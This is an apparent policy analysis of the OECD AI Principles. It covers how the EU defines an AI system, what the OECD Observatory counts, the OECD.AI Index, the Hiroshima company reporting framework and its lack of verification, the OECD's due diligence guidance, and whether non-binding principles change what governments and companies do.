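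The guidelines exclude a chess program that scores positions by preset rules and uses minimax, a method of searching ahead on the assumption that each player will choose the best move. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked roughly this way, yet the OECD post discusses it as an example of symbolic AI. The two organisations therefore have almost the same definition but apparently disagree about one of the best-known systems in the field's history. The guidelines are also not entirely consistent, since they elsewhere list "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques.

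More money depends on how the guidelines treat regression, a standard statistical technique for estimating one quantity from others. The guidelines name linear and logistic regression as established methods and exclude systems that accelerate or approximate such methods. Banks have used logistic regression to score loan applicants for decades. The passage could exclude only tools that speed up the calculation, or it could exclude the scoring model itself. If it excludes the model, the Act's rules on AI systems would not apply to it, however much it affected applicants.

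The Commission's guidelines on the definition of an AI system still appear to stand. The European Commission approved a draft in February 2025 and formally adopted it that July. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, but *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a notice from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, describes the main changes as concerning deadlines, supervision and implementation. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reported that the Commission issued other guidelines in July 2026 on subjects such as general-purpose models and transparency. The guidelines on the definition are not binding, though, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A court could decide that a program that infers is an AI system, however simple the program is.

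### Too broad, or too vague?

Lawyers have complained about the uncertainty. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a legal commentary, says Article 3(1) "leaves many unanswered questions" that recital 12 does not fully resolve. It adds that breaching the Act's prohibitions can cost a company up to 7% of its annual worldwide turnover. *EU Commission publishes Guidelines on definition of an "AI system"*, from the Irish law firm Matheson, says the guidelines did not give businesses the legal certainty they had hoped for.

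The OECD meant its definition to be broad. The memorandum describes it as inclusive, covering both simple and complex systems, and notes that a simple system can still carry risk. It addresses the objection that the definition is too broad by saying that a law may need further criteria to "narrow or otherwise tailor" it to its own context. Governments can also leave the definition broad and attach duties only to certain uses, as the EU does. The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. Colorado's 2024 act similarly excluded spreadsheets and spam filters from its "high-risk" category unless they played a substantial part in consequential decisions, such as those on jobs or loans.

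This addresses the definition's breadth well, but does less about its vagueness. A bank whose scoring model is in a high-risk area still needs to know whether the model is AI. And if every government narrows the definition in its own way, the same program can be an AI system in one country and ordinary software in another, which a common definition was supposed to prevent.

The Council of Europe convention also gives countries less room to adapt the definition. According to its explanatory report, which is not an authoritative interpretation, countries may specify it further in domestic law, but "without limiting its scope". The EU has declared that it will apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act. If the convention enters into force, one could reasonably ask whether the Commission's exclusions are compatible with it. The convention covers only systems that could interfere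 with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so a test case is more likely to involve a credit-scoring model than a chess program.

Agreement on the definition would settle only which programs the principles apply to. The memorandum deliberately leaves liability for harm out of the definition. A scoring model that discriminates against applicants is as much an AI system as one that treats them fairly, and governments that agree on this still have no common test for which one is trustworthy.

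## Have the principles changed what governments and companies do?

The principles have influenced what governments write. Several countries built them into national strategies and guidelines, and lawmakers in Europe and the United States borrowed the OECD's definition of an AI system. There is much less evidence that the principles changed what governments or companies do. Nearly all of that evidence comes from governments' and companies' own accounts of what they do, and much of it would look the same if the OECD had never adopted the principles.

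### What the Observatory counts

The main source on government AI policies is the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, an online platform the OECD launched in February 2020. Twice a year, the OECD invites national contact points in about 70 jurisdictions to report their AI policies through a structured survey, with fields such as budget and target group. The answers go into a public database.

The 2024 Report counted 1,020 initiatives in 70 jurisdictions as of January 2024, of which Adherents and the European Union had reported 850. Of the 46 Adherents, 41 had a national AI strategy and three more were writing one, whereas only a few countries had one in 2017. The OECD concluded that the number of initiatives and their fit with the principles "demonstrate Adherents' commitment" to implementing them.

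That conclusion is too strong. The principles are so broad that almost any AI policy fits at least one of them. A government that funds AI research and trains programmers for purely commercial reasons counts as following recommendations 2.1 and 2.4, even if its officials have never read them. Governments also report their policies in the survey but not their failures, so a police force's misuse of facial recognition does not change the count.

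Some of the OECD's examples are also older than the principles, so any influence in those cases ran from national law to the OECD. Under transparency, the 2024 Report lists France's Digital Republic Law and the EU's data protection regulation, both from 2016. One of the stricter measures in the report, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, requires federal institutions to publish an impact assessment before they launch an automated system. It took effect in April 2019, a month before ministers adopted the principles.

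Susan Ariel Aaronson of George Washington University checked the database in *Building Trust in AI* (2023), a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. She and a research assistant went through all 814 initiatives that 61 countries and the EU had listed by August 2022 and compared them with national websites. About 30 entries were blank, and some links did not work. Governments said they had evaluated 48 of the initiatives, but 27 of those had no link to an evaluation. Aaronson found only four evaluations, none completely independent.

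Aaronson also found entries with start dates of 1969, 1984, 1986 and 1991, which suggests that governments had relabelled existing programmes as AI policy. Only 41 entries, about 5%, had a word such as "trust", "responsible", "inclusive" or "ethical" in the title. Searching titles is a crude test, since it misses Canada's directive. The OECD put 170 initiatives under the values-based principles, but that is still only about a fifth of the database.

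OECD staff replied that most of the initiatives dated from 2019 and 2020, so it might be too early to evaluate them. This was a reasonable answer in 2022 for the newer programmes, but not for those that had been running for decades. CIGI's paper still calls the Observatory the world's best source on public AI policy. The database is useful for finding out what governments say they are doing, but its size is not a measure of influence.

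In an OECD questionnaire of December 2023, most Adherents reported that the principles had helped them, mainly as a foundation for national policy and a way to align with other countries. But some had found them hard to turn into practical measures because they are so general. Several thought the principles might not be enough on their own and that governments also needed regulation. One wanted more work on whether the principles are effective, particularly against risks from the most advanced systems.

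However, few governments answered some parts of the questionnaire. The OECD's chart of the opportunities that governments saw in generative AI is based on 17 respondents, and its chart of the risks on seven. Yet the accompanying text attributes a view of the main risks to "most Adherents", although seven would be about 15% of the 46.

### Citing the principles and resembling them

A better test of influence is whether a government's own documents draw on the principles. The clearest example is the OECD's definition of an AI system. Legislators reproduced its distinctive wording, as did the Council of Europe, which explained why.

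National strategies are the next best evidence. According to the OECD, Italy, Korea and Türkiye built the principles into theirs, and Lithuania included some of them. Denmark and Ireland put them into public-sector guidelines, and Mexico used them as a reference for recommendations on personal data. In other cases the OECD's language is vaguer. It says Israeli and British principles "reflect" its own, which could mean anything from deliberate borrowing to similarity.

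A policy's resemblance to the OECD principles is weak evidence that they influenced it, because similar ideas were already in circulation. The European Commission's expert group, for example, had published its guidelines before the OECD adopted its principles. Two governments that favour transparency and accountability may have read the same academic papers or hired the same consultants. Even a citation may not show influence, if officials settled the policy first and then looked for an international text to support it. Showing influence would require a provision that the government would have left out or written differently without the principles.

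Most governments would probably have written AI strategies without the principles. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records that the number of countries with formal strategies has kept growing, particularly among lower-income economies, most of which have not adhered to the Recommendation. By the Observatory's count, Adherents and the EU had reported about 18 initiatives each by January 2024, and other jurisdictions about seven. This difference may not be due to the principles, because Adherents are on average richer, with larger civil services and closer ties to the OECD, so they would be likely to have more policies and report more of them anyway.

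The principles more plausibly affected the vocabulary of these strategies than whether governments wrote them. Without a common text, governments might have organized their policies under different headings and used incompatible definitions of AI. This effect is modest but matters to a company that has to follow rules in a dozen countries, and Adherents reported international alignment as one of the benefits.

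### An index of half the principles

In February 2026 the OECD published the OECD.AI Index, which was meant to measure progress more systematically (OECD, 2026). The OECD says its statisticians fill in missing values for 28 indicators, convert the indicators to a common scale, then weight and combine them into a single score. The index goes beyond counting policies, but like any composite, it depends on the weights its designers choose.

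The index has five components, one for each of the recommendations to governments, and none for the values-based principles, but the OECD calls it "uniquely anchored in the ten OECD AI Principles". A country could score well by investing in computing power and training even if its welfare agency refused benefits using a system that nobody could explain. Investment is probably much easier to compare across countries than fairness, but the index omits the half of the text that gives "trustworthy" its meaning.

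The index also covers only OECD members, so other Adherents such as Egypt and Saudi Arabia have no score yet. The OECD plans to extend it as data become available. The OECD states that the index is neither a country ranking nor an "absolute measure of implementation", and advises caution in comparing years because the indicators and data may change between editions. That makes the index less useful for finding out whether a government changed course after adopting the principles.

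### What companies report, and who checks

For companies, the closest thing to a monitoring scheme is the Hiroshima reporting framework. In 2023 the G7 group of large advanced economies agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, which builds on the OECD AI Principles. At the G7's request, the OECD designed a questionnaire on how organisations apply the code, and launched the framework in February 2025. The first version of the questionnaire had 39 questions under seven themes, including risk evaluation, security, incident management and the labelling of AI-generated content.

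The OECD published 25 reports in 2025. A second version of the questionnaire followed in mid-2026, which added questions on AI agents and tick-boxes alongside the written answers. According to *Inside AI risk management*, an OECD staff blog post, organisations submitted 31 reports under this version between June and September 2026. Four more appeared in November.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Salesforce reported in both years, and Google appears to have too. Cohere, a Canadian developer, joined in 2026. Amazon reported in 2025 but had not reported again by late November 2026. Meta, xAI and Mistral, the leading French developer, have not reported at all. Chinese developers seem to be ineligible, because the first version's rules required an organisation to be based in an OECD member, an Adherent or a member of the Global Partnership on AI, a related intergovernmental body.

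The rest of the list includes Japanese telecoms companies, the Paris transport operator RATP, several very small consultancies and a preparatory school in Korea. No French organisation reported in 2025, but nine of the 31 reports published in October 2026 were French. France held the G7 presidency that year and helped to launch the second version, so participation may depend a good deal on which government asks. Nine of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 had not reported again by late November.

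The OECD does not check whether the reports are true. *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* said the OECD would verify that an organisation was eligible, had answered every question and had supplied working links, but would not assess the substance of its answers. The OECD's current disclaimer says it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" submissions before publishing them. The pilot rules allowed the OECD to remove an organisation from the list if its report was inaccurate or its conduct was inconsistent with the report. The penalty would be the loss of a logo on a web page, and somebody outside the OECD would presumably have to discover the inaccuracy first.

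In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) examined the first 24 reports, surveyed 110 people in the field and interviewed some of those involved. They found most answers "high-level and difficult to verify". Companies described testing programmes without giving error rates or benchmark results, and often did not distinguish what they were doing from what they planned to do. Part of the problem was the questions, many of which asked whether an organisation does a certain thing. The reports also varied widely in length, with Microsoft's listed at 60 pages and Anthropic's at 10, though a short report that links to detailed documents may be more informative than a long one.

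They were more positive about the effects inside companies. Filling in the report can make a company clarify who is responsible for what and notice gaps in its policies. But this is a claim about what reporting can do. Their survey asked companies whether the process had encouraged changes to internal policy, which is the question that matters most here, and their findings give no count of the answers. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that had helped to develop the framework submitted a report. (The study appeared at the Brookings Institution, which receives unrestricted donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one of its authors has since joined Amazon's cloud business.)

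The second version has produced more specific information. *Governing agentic AI*, another OECD staff post, reports that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy AI agents. Twenty of the 26 reported specific practices to identify the risks of agents, but only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools an agent can use and the data it can reach, rather than the model alone. These are still companies' own accounts, but a low number is more credible than a high one here because companies have no obvious reason to hide good practices. The low number also gives customers and regulators something definite to ask about.

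It is still hard to attribute any of this to the principles. The largest developers already published safety policies and technical documentation, and several just linked to those documents. The framework may have made existing practices easier to find without adding new ones.

### Due diligence

The OECD has tried a more practical approach in its Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI, published on 19 February 2026. Due diligence here means looking for harm that a business might cause or contribute to, and dealing with it. The guidance applies the six steps that the OECD already uses for other industries. For a bank with a credit-scoring model, they would work roughly as follows:

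1. The bank writes responsible conduct into its policies and management, and puts someone in charge of the model's effects.
2. It identifies and assesses actual and possible harms, such as discrimination against some applicants, including harms that arise at its suppliers.
3. It stops, prevents or reduces those harms, perhaps by retraining the model or withdrawing it.
4. It tracks whether the measures worked.
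5. It communicates what it found and did.
6. It provides remedy, or helps to provide it, for people it has harmed.

This is much closer to an instruction than "AI actors should respect human rights". It covers not only developers but also investors, hardware suppliers and ordinary businesses that use AI.

OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups that lobbied for a stronger text, was disappointed, mainly because the guidance does not set out the wide range of harms that AI can do to human rights, workers, the environment and competition. This gap affects the second step in particular, because a company without a list of harms can overlook those it does not want to find. OECD Watch also objects that the guidance does not specifically name governments as users, and potential misusers, of AI.

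The paper still recommends the guidance for its emphasis on consulting affected people at every step and its practical actions for dealing with harms. It argues that many parallel laws and standards are weaker on consultation and remedy. The guidance also has a procedural advantage because it builds on the OECD's Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises. Governments that adhere to those guidelines must maintain an office that hears complaints against companies. The office cannot fine anyone, but it can offer mediation and publish a statement. This gives someone with a grievance against an AI company a place to take it, which the AI Recommendation does not provide.

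### Do non-binding principles work?

One argument for non-binding principles is that governments can agree on them quickly. The OECD needed about a year for its principles, while the Council of Europe's AI convention still lacks the ratifications it needs. Non-binding texts can also cover more countries, since China and Russia would hardly have signed a treaty with the wording they accepted at the G20. Later laws can also borrow from a voluntary text, as they did with the OECD's definition of an AI system.

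But there is no penalty for ignoring the principles, and the people best placed to report a failure are the ones responsible for it. JD Supra's *AI Watch*, a legal tracker, points out that whether a company has to comply depends on how its government implements the principles. A government can also cite its adherence as a reason not to legislate.

Much of the disagreement is about whether voluntary principles lead to binding rules or replace them, and the record so far supports neither side very well. The EU and the United States adhere to the same principles. The EU has passed a comprehensive AI law, while Stanford HAI describes US federal policy as shifting towards deregulation, even as state legislatures passed a record number of AI bills. The principles probably made the European law easier to write, but domestic politics seems to explain the difference far better than anything in them.

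The speed argument has also weakened. A quick agreement was valuable in 2019, when few governments had any AI policy, but in 2026 the OECD was still launching a toolkit to help governments put principles into practice, according to Digital Watch's *OECD launches AI Policy Toolkit for governments*. Better checking would not require a treaty. Some Adherents have asked for benchmarking and regular monitoring. Bogen and colleagues propose that companies disclose which parts of their reports an independent auditor has reviewed, who the auditor was and what they found.
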